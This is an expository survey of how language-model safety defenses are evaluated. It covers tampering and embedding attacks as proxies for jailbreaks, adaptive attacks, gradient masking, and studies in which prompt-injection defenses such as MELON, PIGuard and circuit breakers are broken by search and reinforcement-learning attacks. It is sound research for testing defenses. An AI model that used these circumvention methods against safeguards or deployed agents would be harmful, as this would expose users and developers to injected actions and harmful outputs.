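Prompt attacks also predicted each other well, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. A tester who wants to predict how a model will do against one automated prompt attack may therefore learn more from running another than from attacking the activations. Internal attacks are more useful if future prompt attacks differ from today's.

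Che and colleagues also found that three principal components, which are weighted combinations of the eleven attacks, accounted for 89% of the variation in the attacks' success. They take this as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms. The choice of models could also partly explain it, since eight successive versions of one model are likely to respond to attacks in similar ways. The first component mainly separated the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the other nine, which fits the lack of correlation between those two and the prompt attacks.

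### A secret attack and a forecast

The five prompt attacks were well known, so they were only a stand-in for attacks that nobody has foreseen. For a harder test, the group used a proprietary prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Only the co-authors affiliated with the institute had access to it and knew how it worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than for the five known attacks, but pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated with the attack's success.

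The number of exceptions rose from one to five when the attack was new to most of the group. Five exceptions among the 65 models in the chart should not be treated as an error rate of 8%, because the models aren't independent. They all come from eight unlearning methods applied to a single base model.

The results carried over less well to a different test than to a different attack. The institute also had its own evaluation of dangerous biology skills, and models' ordinary scores on the two tests correlated at 0.64. After allowing for this correlation, most tampering results from the first test did little to predict how a model would do on the second. Pruning and benign fine-tuning were again the exceptions.

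In another experiment, Che and colleagues tested how well an evaluator who has run only a few attacks could predict the worst that any of six prompt attacks, including the secret one, could do. They fitted a linear regression on the models from all but one unlearning method, predicted the results for the method they had left out, and repeated this for each method. The best predictions from three prompt attacks explained 77% of the variation. When the three could include tampering attacks, this rose to 82%.

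That is a modest gain. Adding tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of the average, rather than worst-case, success of prompt attacks. The group also notes that each of the five most accurate trios of attacks included at least one tampering attack. But more than 90% of all possible trios include one, so this could easily happen by chance.

Che and colleagues think the experiment understates how useful tampering can be. The two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, work in much the same way and correlate at 0.88, so an evaluator who has run one can largely predict the other. A new attack in the real world might not resemble any attack the evaluator has run. This argument is reasonable, but it also means that the value of tampering is hardest to measure for unfamiliar attacks, where it would matter most.

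### Models trained to refuse

Most jailbreaks target a model that still has dangerous knowledge but refuses to share it. Che and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, most of which had extra training to refuse harmful requests. Adversarial fine-tuning again did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine. The exception was an "uncensored" model trained to comply with every request. It had little for fine-tuning to undo, like the original Llama 3 in the biology experiment.

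There was no clear correlation between tampering and the five prompt attacks. Nine models are too few to rule one out, but this experiment did not confirm the positive correlations seen among the unlearned models. Three components accounted for 96% of the variation, but this is less impressive than it looks because nine models can produce at most eight components.

The group then tried Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. Its success correlated with that of the tampering attacks, but tampering no longer tended to do better. The bound therefore failed for the strongest prompt attack in the experiment. The fine-tuning runs were very short, and longer ones might have restored the bound. A tester who relies on such a bound has to put enough effort into the internal attack that it still outperforms prompt attacks as other people improve them.

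### When every model fails

In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the study, Casper (2025) recommends that evaluators fine-tune even closed models if they want a cautious estimate of how vulnerable those models are to prompts. He also argues that a closed model's resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could be the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. But he says the best defenses at the time could withstand fine-tuning on no more than dozens of examples, so a developer who adopted this standard could not have released any model.

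Tests on more models have the same difficulty. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 with special defenses. They tried 40 settings for each attack on each model and discarded any settings that lowered general knowledge by more than a tenth. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 on how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Under the worst attack, every model scored above 0.74.

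One of the five was a LAT-trained Llama 3. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, a model of this kind complied with fewer than 7% of harmful requests under each automated prompt attack. If tampering results are an upper bound on the danger from prompts, the bound is very loose for that model. Hossain and colleagues studied open-weight models, and their scores are little help to a developer choosing between two models that will be available only through an API.

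Embedding attacks can also be too strong to be useful for ranking defenses. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted embedding attacks essentially always succeed against every defense it compares. Limiting how far the attacks could move the embedding vectors might not have helped, because the vectors in successful attacks had almost the same length and direction as the originals.

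The study instead limited how many numbers the attacker could change. In Gemma 2 9B, each token's vector has 3,584 numbers, and an attacker who controls 3.125% of them can change 112, at the same places in every vector. A tester can raise this share gradually and see which model breaks first. This gives a usable ranking, much as the compute needed to reach a 50% success rate did for Ehghaghi and colleagues. It doesn't show how many prompts would work, and nobody knows which share corresponds to an attacker who can only write prompts.

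### Plain requests as a proxy

A proxy for prompt attacks doesn't have to attack the model's internals. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) compared three proxies that take little compute on 33 open models: sending the harmful request unchanged, prefilling the start of a compliant answer, and running an embedding-space attack.

They measured the proxies against an artificial attacker who combined six methods:

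| Attack | Prompts tried per request |
|---|---|
| GCG | 250 |
| AmpleGCG (a model trained to write GCG-style suffixes) | 200 |
| Human-written jailbreak templates | 112 |
| AutoDAN | 100 |
| BEAST | 40 |
| PAIR | 25 |
| Total | 727 |

The attacker counted as successful on a request if any of the 727 prompts produced an answer that two separate classifiers both labeled harmful. The experiment used 300 requests per model, for a total of more than seven million attempts.

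Across model families, plain requests, which need no special access, best predicted how the models ranked under the combined attack. Their Spearman correlation with the combined attack was 0.94, compared with 0.90 for embedding attacks, which need the model's weights, and 0.79 for prefilling. Kendall's coefficient gave the same order, at 0.83, 0.73 and 0.61.

Plain requests, however, were useless for estimating how often the combined attack would succeed. They usually worked less than 5% of the time, except on models that the combined attack almost always broke. The success rate of embedding attacks had a much more linear relationship with that of the combined attack, with a Pearson correlation of 0.87. A tester who has already run both attacks on some models could fit a line to the results and use it to estimate the combined attack's success rate on a new model from embedding attacks alone,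 provided the new model resembles the old ones.

The embedding attack is much faster than the combined attack. On one H100 graphics processor, the combined attack took an average of 1,731 seconds per request, or about six days for the 300 requests on a single model. The embedding attack took about five seconds per request, or 25 minutes for all 300. Plain requests and prefilling took about one second each.

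Plain requests ranked models best only when Beyer and colleagues used about 50 or more of them. With fewer, embedding attacks did better. If a model complies with 2% of plain requests, a tester who sends 20 has a 67% chance of seeing no failures and being unable to distinguish it from a model that never complies. With 300 requests, that chance falls to about 0.2%. Embedding attacks succeed more often, so a small sample is enough to tell models apart.

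This advantage may grow as models improve. If a model complies with one plain request in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Beyer and colleagues expect the number of requests needed to rise as models comply less often. The models they tested had fewer than about 10 billion parameters, and they note that larger models and other attacks still need testing.

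They also tested whether developers could use the proxies during training. They trained Llama 3 8B with a defense called circuit breakers for 1 to 300 steps and attacked each version. The results of all three proxies roughly tracked those of the full attack, and plain requests again gave the best ranking. A developer could use the proxies to pick the most promising versions and run the six-day attack only on those.

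Newer evidence comes from larger models, though it doesn't involve internal attacks. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predicted jailbreak rates for 79 models, from a one-billion-parameter Llama to proprietary systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They sent the same few prompts to every model, converted each answer into a vector with a text-embedding model, and measured how far apart any two models' answers were. They then predicted a new model's jailbreak rate from the rates of the models whose answers were closest to its own.

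The method combined this prediction with a simple count of the new model's failures. With 50 prompts instead of the full 2,622, it picked out the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.25. With only five prompts, a version that also accounted for each prompt's difficulty estimated the jailbreak rate with an average error of 11 percentage points.

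Harmless questions predicted jailbreak rates about as well as a typical category of harmful ones did. How a model generally answers is evidently related to how carefully its developer trained it. This could explain some of the correlations in this field, since a model with more safety training may do better against most kinds of attack, whether or not those attacks exploit the same weakness. The prompts were also fixed in advance, so Helm and colleagues were predicting a model's failure rate on a standard set of attacks, not what a determined attacker could achieve by adapting to the model.

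### Vectors that don't work on a second model

GCG strings made for one model can work on another, but vectors generally don't. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using two simple networks that give identical outputs but store information differently.

The first network turns an input $x$ into an internal state $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $w$ is a vector. The second stores $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, and outputs its dot product with $Q^{\top}w$. $Q$ and $Q^{-1}$ cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any input that fools one also fools the other.

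Now suppose an attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the internal state. The outputs change by

$$w \cdot \delta \quad\text{in the first network and}\quad w \cdot Q\delta \quad\text{in the second.}$$

For instance, the first network might store "reveal the ending" in its first coordinate and "be polite" in its second, while the second network stores them in the reverse order. The same push along the first coordinate would then make the first network reveal the ending and the second network more polite.

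If $Q$ is a random rotation and the attacker has chosen the most damaging $\delta$ of a given length for the first network, the ratio $R$ of the harm in the second network to the harm in the first averages zero. Half the time the push even helps. Its typical size shrinks as the number of dimensions $H$ grows, and the chance of a strong effect falls exponentially:

$$P(|R| \ge t) \le 2e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$$

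For vectors of 768 numbers, the chance that the push has at least a fifth of its original effect is less than one in two million.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't differ by random rotations alone, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Altered images that fooled one classifier often fooled the others, but changes to the internal layers rarely worked on other classifiers. For language models, they optimized a string of 80 input vectors to jailbreak one model and put the same vectors into others of the same width. The vectors mostly had no effect on the other models, but they also worked inconsistently on the models they were made for, which weakens the comparison.

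The vectors did carry over between closely related models. The group fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved versions during training, giving 13 models including the original. A jailbreak made for one often worked just as well on another. The average cosine similarity between these models' internal states was above 0.9 (1 means that two vectors point the same way), compared with less than 0.05 for models that different developers had trained independently.

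Internal attacks may still predict prompt attacks on the same model. Che's and Beyer's groups made new vectors for each model they tested, so their proxies didn't depend on vectors transferring between models. But testers can't publish a standard set of harmful vectors as they can a list of jailbreak prompts, and they need white-box access to every model they compare.

Che and colleagues' correlations may not generalize to unrelated models. Their 65 models all descend from one Llama 3, so their internal states are probably similar, and a change of a given size to those states may have much the same effect in each model. Beyer and colleagues' rank correlation of 0.90 for embedding attacks across six model families is some evidence that comparing unrelated models this way can still work, at least at the embedding layer and for small models.

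## Adaptive attacks and the rules for evaluating a defense

Most prompt attacks in these comparisons were well-known methods that the testers applied to every model in the same way. A real attacker who learns that a developer has added a filter or special training may design an attack to get around it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, and it often succeeds where standard attacks fail.

### Knowledge, access and budget

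A label such as "black-box" often combines three separate facts about an attacker: what they know about the defense, which parts of the system they can read or change, and how much computation they can use. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) treat computational effort as a separate capability but group access with knowledge, even though an attacker can have either one without the other.

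Suppose the developer of the detective-novel model blocks every message that contains both "killed" and "Ackroyd". A user who has only a chat window but has read about the filter can get past it by asking who was responsible for the death at Fernly Park. Someone who has downloaded the weights but has never heard of the filter may spend days optimizing a message on their own copy and then find that the live service blocks it.

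Some experiments change only one of the three. MELON is a defense for agents, which are models that read files or emails and take actions for a user. It guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarize that material, and raises an alarm if the agent repeats any action from the first run. Nasr and colleagues attacked it with an automated search that used no information about how MELON worked, and succeeded 76% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The success rate rose to 95% when they gave the search full information about the defense.

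The attacker's budget can matter as much. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted 87% of prompt injections when the attacker could send 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget.

Testers usually assume that the attacker knows the defense. This assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply Kerckhoffs's principle even to attackers with black-box access, because they think it unreasonable to expect a defense's design to stay secret.

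The rules let the defender keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each input qualifies, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

Kerckhoffs's principle does not specify an attacker's access or budget. Testers can tell the attacker everything about the defense while limiting them to a chat window and a few hundred messages. Critics of worst-case testing can therefore accept the principle and still demand realistic access.

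### Early defenses for image classifiers

These rules came out of a series of failed defenses for image classifiers. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed a training method called defensive distillation, which cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed the drop to distillation shrinking the gradients that attackers follow by a factor of $10^{30}$.

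Softmax can shrink gradients this much without making a network safer. If one of two classes scores $z$ higher than the other, the lower-scoring class has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{z})$. The gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is about $e^{-z}$ when $z$ is large. Raising $z$ from 5 to 74 shrinks the gradient by a factor of about $10^{30}$ but doesn't change which class the network predicts.

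In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that distillation had inflated the scores going into softmax. They scaled the scores back down during the attack and made two other minor changes. A standard attack then made the network classify 96.4% of handwritten digits as a digit the attacker chose, by changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels. Soon afterwards, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

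Other researchers tried to detect altered pictures instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten such detectors and broke all of them, with both white-box and black-box access. Many failed even against an attacker who did not know about the detector.

### Gradient masking on a staircase

A defense masks gradients when it leaves the attacks in place but removes the slope that leads to them. Suppose an attacker can change one number $x$ between 0 and 1, starts at 0.25, and wins if the loss reaches 0.8. Without a defense, the loss is $L(x) = x$. The slope is 1 everywhere, so the attacker follows it upward and wins. The developer then rounds the loss down to the nearest tenth:

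$$D(x) = \frac{\lfloor 10x \rfloor}{10}$$

Rounding turns the curve into a staircase. It is flat at 0.25, so an attacker who follows the gradient never moves, and the tester records a loss of 0.2. But $D(0.8)$ is still 0.8, so the same change to $x$ still works. The rounding has lowered the measured risk $\hat{R}$ without lowering the true worst case $R(A)$.

An attacker who ignores the gradient can compare two points that are farther apart:

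$$\frac{D(0.45) - D(0.05)}{0.4} = \frac{0.4 - 0}{0.4} = 1$$

This recovers the original slope, and the attacker needs only the values of the loss to compute it.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for gradient masking in nine defenses from a single conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven depended on it. Some had steps like the staircase, some added randomness that made each gradient unreliable, and some ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. The group broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The remaining two defenses were forms of adversarial training, and the group could not refute their claims.

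They also list five signs that a defense may be masking gradients:

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One large step works better than many small ones | The search with many steps has probably got stuck |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker can use every black-box method too |
| Attacks with no limit on the changes don't always succeed | The attacker could replace the whole picture |
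| Random guessing finds failures that the gradient search missed | The gradient is pointing nowhere useful |
| Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate | The larger set contains every attack in the smaller one |

Such a sign went unnoticed in one of the nine papers. Its defense, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. In the paper's tests, the defended classifier was right 80% of the time under a white-box attack, but only 67% of the time on altered pictures made for a different model. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defense forward but replaced its steps with a smooth ramp when they computed gradients. This attack reduced accuracy to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training without the encoding.

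Another paper tested its randomized defense against an attack covering a few of the possible random settings, and called an attack covering many more "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over randomly drawn settings and reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Researchers then began to attack their own defenses adaptively, and by 2020 nearly every new defense paper included such an attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen of these defenses from leading conferences and found better attacks on all of them. In many of the papers, researchers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defense without considering what the new defense required.

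One of the thirteen defenses deliberately masked gradients by keeping only the largest activations in each layer and setting the rest to zero. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the model's loss as they changed a picture in one direction by up to 0.1%, and found flat stretches with sudden jumps. To estimate the overall slope despite the jumps, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture. Their attack reduced the accuracy of the best version of the defense from a claimed 50% to 0.16%.

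A different defense rejected pictures whose scores reacted unusually to random noise, and reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks. The group altered each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. Once the attack also accounted for the noise, the detector caught none of the altered pictures but still raised false alarms on unaltered ones. No single method would have broken all thirteen defenses, and the group concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

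### What counts as breaking a defense

Carlini and colleagues ask for a precise threat model because a claim that a defense works can't be tested without one. An attack breaks the defense only if it stays within that threat model. If a developer claims that typed messages can't get the detective-novel model to reveal the ending, someone who extracts the ending by steering the model's activations has learned something useful about the model but has not refuted the claim.

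They see no justification for testing a defense only against attackers who don't know about it. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 study of ten detectors to show how weak some of the detectors were. They later regretted not saying so explicitly, and discouraged others from citing the study to justify such tests.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting the best attack on each example, not the best average. Let $s(a,x)$ be 1 if attack $a$ works on request $x$ and 0 otherwise. For $n$ requests,

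$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \max_a s(a,x) \;\ge\; \max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x s(a,x)$$

If one attack works on half the requests and another works on the other half, each has a 50% success rate, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every request.

The guide by Carlini and colleagues accommodates both sides of the argument about realistic attackers. They write that a defense meant for security should have a threat model that describes some real adversary, but that the tester should imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who works within that model for as long as necessary. The guide's long checklist can't replace this effort. They warn that a useless defense could satisfy every item, and that some of the strongest defenses don't satisfy them all.

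Language models make these rules harder to apply. In tests on images, a tester could check an attack by removing all limits on it and seeing whether it always worked. Schwinn and colleagues point out that automated attacks on language models often fail even without limits, so a failure may only mean that the attack is weak.

Success is also harder to recognize. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe an extreme case in which a defense blocks every answer that a judge model considers harmful, and the tester scores the defense with the same judge. The defense gets a perfect score even if the judge misses harmful answers. Attackers can also exploit a scoring rule. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker model to make another model print a chosen phrase, and the attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times, which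 raised its score but showed little about the defense. For this reason, they checked their successful attacks by hand.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues found that researchers working on language models had largely forgotten these lessons. Many papers tested a defense on a fixed list of old attack prompts, or ran a standard method such as GCG without adapting it to the defense. The group attacked twelve defenses, each with one or more of four methods: gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers.

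In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposed a prompt, received the defended system's response and a score, and tried again for five rounds. The group ran 32 such sessions for each test case and updated the attacker's weights to favor prompts that had worked. The evolutionary search did not change the attacker's weights. One model rewrote the most promising earlier prompts, another rated the results from 1 to 10, and the search stopped after 800 queries.

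The table shows results for prompt injection on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. "Fixed" is a standard attack text that comes with AgentDojo, and "search" is the evolutionary search. The second column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defense | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
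| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON (second run) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

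The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. The search succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time, so a tester who relied on the fixed attack would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe. PIGuard held up best with Gemini, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The Protect AI figures leave out some attacks that the detector made impossible, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

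Defenses that retrain the model did no better. Meta SecAlign reported that 2% of fixed attacks succeeded, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against StruQ, another defense against prompt injection, in every case the group tried, and against circuit breakers on every request. RPO, which adds an optimized safety text to the prompt, failed against 98% of reinforcement learning attacks and 96% of gradient attacks.

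These results refute the original claims more clearly than they show which defenses are stronger, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defenses and chose the attack they expected to work best against each one.

### People and automated search

More than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes, and they beat every defense they faced. The organizers didn't tell them which defenses were running, or whether there were any, so their success didn't depend on the full knowledge that an attacker is assumed to have under Kerckhoffs's principle. But they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt, which is feedback that an attacker who hides instructions in a stranger's email usually doesn't get.

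At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The success rate per attempt was much lower. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defense and 0.4% worked against MELON. MELON made attacks on that agent much harder but not impossible. PromptGuard gave no such protection on its test task, where attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with the detector (23.8%) than without it (9.3%).

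Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one defense, RPO. They consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable, because the attacker has to turn the optimized vectors back into tokens and a small change in wording can alter the model's behavior unpredictably. They recommend attacks that work directly on text, and the method that needs the most access was not the strongest. Extra access never weakens an attacker's best attack, but a tester who runs only a gradient attack and calls the result "white-box robustness" may well overstate how robust the defense is.

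### The same defenses with an uninformed and an informed attacker

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested several defenses in what they call black-box and white-box settings. The black-box attacker optimized a 20-token suffix against the undefended model and then tried it once on the defended model. The white-box attacker optimized the suffix through the whole defended system. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B refused when given 50 harmful requests under the group's own attack.

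| Defense | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 0% |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 100% | 0% |
| Reminder to behave responsibly | 98% | 0% |
| Trained defensive prompt | 100% | 0% |
| Random replacement of tokens | 100% | 82% |
| Random masking of tokens | 100% | 80% |

Access may not be the only reason the results differed between the two settings, because the black-box attacker also didn't know about the defense and never queried it. A real chat user is in a better position than this attacker, because they can see how the defended system responds and adjust.

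Further tests on the perplexity filter help separate these factors. With 100 steps of optimization, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Optimizing against the undefended model instead lowered the success rate to 8%. Adding gradients to help choose tokens reduced it from 88% to 42.7%, with results between 4% and 82% in three runs. Increasing the budget to 500 steps raised the success rate to 99.3%.

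The strongest version of the attack therefore needed no gradients. It searched by trial and error, guided by the probability that the defended system would give a compliant answer. Chat users can't see that probability, but seeing it is much less access than having the weights. The group counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so some of these answers may have been harmless.

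Chen and colleagues don't believe the high robustness figures for the two randomized defenses. They think 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means, and that the randomness only kept the search from finding attacks, as it had with image classifiers. So they also looked for a guarantee that no search could disprove.

Suppose a detector judges many copies of a message, each with every token masked at random with probability $\beta$, and averages its verdicts. If an attacker changes $d$ tokens, a copy hides all of them with probability $\beta^d$, and the detector then sees nothing of the attack. If the average score for the original message was $p$, the score after the attack is at least

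$$p - (1 - \beta^d)$$

Even with a perfect $p = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, this leaves 0.000061 after seven changes and 0.000015 after eight. The group's detector raises an alarm at 0.000046, so the guarantee can cover at most seven changed tokens. With Llama 3 as the detector, it covered 6.57 on average. In a related test, raising the alarm threshold to 0.1 reduced the average to zero. For a 20-token suffix, the guarantee does not apply and the attack results are probably too optimistic, so the true robustness of these defenses is unknown.

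### How much effort should count

If testers can use unlimited compute, perhaps every defense will fail, and the test will no longer distinguish good defenses from bad ones. A defense that makes attacks require a lot of compute could still be worth having, which is why Ehghaghi and colleagues argued for measuring an attack's compute.

Athalye and colleagues had already rejected artificial limits on compute. They don't consider a model more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds rather than one. Nasr and colleagues accept a defense that is as hard to break as a good cipher, but not one that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could break in 24 hours.

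Breaking the defenses in the AgentDojo table took far less effort than that. Successful searches against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 queries, and PIGuard raised this to 46. The highest median for any combination of defense and model was 110 queries, for MELON with GPT-5 Mini, so a limited attacker is enough to show that these defenses are weak.

The objection is stronger where the search often failed. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time, but they did not test this. A service that suspends accounts after a few suspicious messages might never face an attacker with such a budget. Its developer could reasonably claim that the service withstands attackers who get a hundred attempts, but should not call it robust without stating that number. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers.

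### Newer attacks and defenses

*Revisiting JBShield* (May 2026) describes adaptive testing as a prerequisite for credible safety claims about language models. However, most evaluations still used fixed lists of attacks, according to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026).

A standard attack that adapts by itself would make better tests easier to run. Image classifiers have one, called AutoAttack, and *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) proposes a counterpart for language models. The method trains an attacker model by rewarding prompts that lead to harmful answers, and needs only black-box access to the target. It did considerably better than earlier methods against a GLM 5.3 model protected by a separate detector, without being adjusted for that defense. This is some evidence against Tramèr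 and colleagues' view that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, although a skilled person might still find failures that the method misses.

The most promising defenses don't rely on the model to protect itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested nine setups in which a model had to keep secrets, using an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that depended on the model eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. A developer can write such a check when they know exactly which text must not get out, but not for something like instructions for building a weapon, because they can't list every possible version.

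A program can restrict an agent's actions rather than its words. CaMeL, for example, has the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so hidden instructions can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues left such defenses out of their tests because the attacks they used were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They also note that these defenses suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

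*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) describes a way to test CaMeL and a similar system, Progent, against an attacker who knows the rules they enforce. The attacker may also try to talk the user into approving a forbidden action, so the protocol counts how often the agent asks for approval. When the paper appeared, nobody knew whether these defenses would withstand a strong attack of this kind.

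## Defenses built on internal representations whose robustness was overstated

Nasr and colleagues' prompt attack, which used reinforcement learning, got past a defense called circuit breakers on every request. In 2024 the developers of circuit breakers had tested the defense against attackers who could change a model's input vectors and activations, and those attacks had rarely worked. But a re-test soon showed that the attacks had been too weak for their failure to be good evidence that the defense would withstand prompts.

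### How circuit breakers work

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) wanted a defense that did not depend on foreseeing attacks. They reasoned that a model must represent harmful content internally before writing it, whatever attack is used, so training that disrupts this representation would keep the model from finishing the harmful answer. They call their main method representation rerouting.

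Circuit breaker training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set consists of harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored model. The retain set consists of ordinary conversations and harmless questions that overcautious models tend to refuse. Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so its activations on them may be those of a model about to refuse. Zou and colleagues therefore kept only the harmful answers in the circuit breaker set. They also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would not lose its ability to refuse.

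Let $h_{\text{orig}}$ be the original model's activations on a piece of text and $h_{\text{new}}$ those of the model in training. On the circuit breaker set, the loss is the cosine of the angle between them, cut off at zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{h_{\text{orig}} \cdot h_{\text{new}}}{\lVert h_{\text{orig}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}\rVert}\right)$$

On the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two:

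$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert$$

Suppose the detective-novel model has the activations (3, 4) while it writes "The murderer is". At the start of training the two models are identical, so the cosine between their activations is 1. If training moves the new activations to (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0 and the rerouting loss is zero. The later layers then receive a vector at right angles to the one they received before training, and the model typically produces gibberish. The retain loss keeps the activations for a question about the weather where they were.

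At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

$$\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. Training therefore begins with disruption alone and ends with equal weight on both losses. Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

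The rerouting loss covers only the activations that the training texts produce. The defense can protect against unknown attacks only if those activations resemble the ones that accompany harmful writing in general. Two findings give reason to doubt that they do. Mishra and colleagues found that a model can write the same text from quite different internal states. When Zou and colleagues trained on a single category of harm, protection against other categories depended largely on how similar those categories were to the one used in training.

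### The 2024 results and the re-test

The table gives some of Zou and colleagues' attack success rates on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilled answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
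| Embedding-space attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Activation steering | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |

The models' scores on tests of general ability barely fell. Zou and colleagues called the embedding attack unrealistically strong and treated it as a proxy for the worst case. In their abstract, they wrote that the method prevents harmful outputs "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks".

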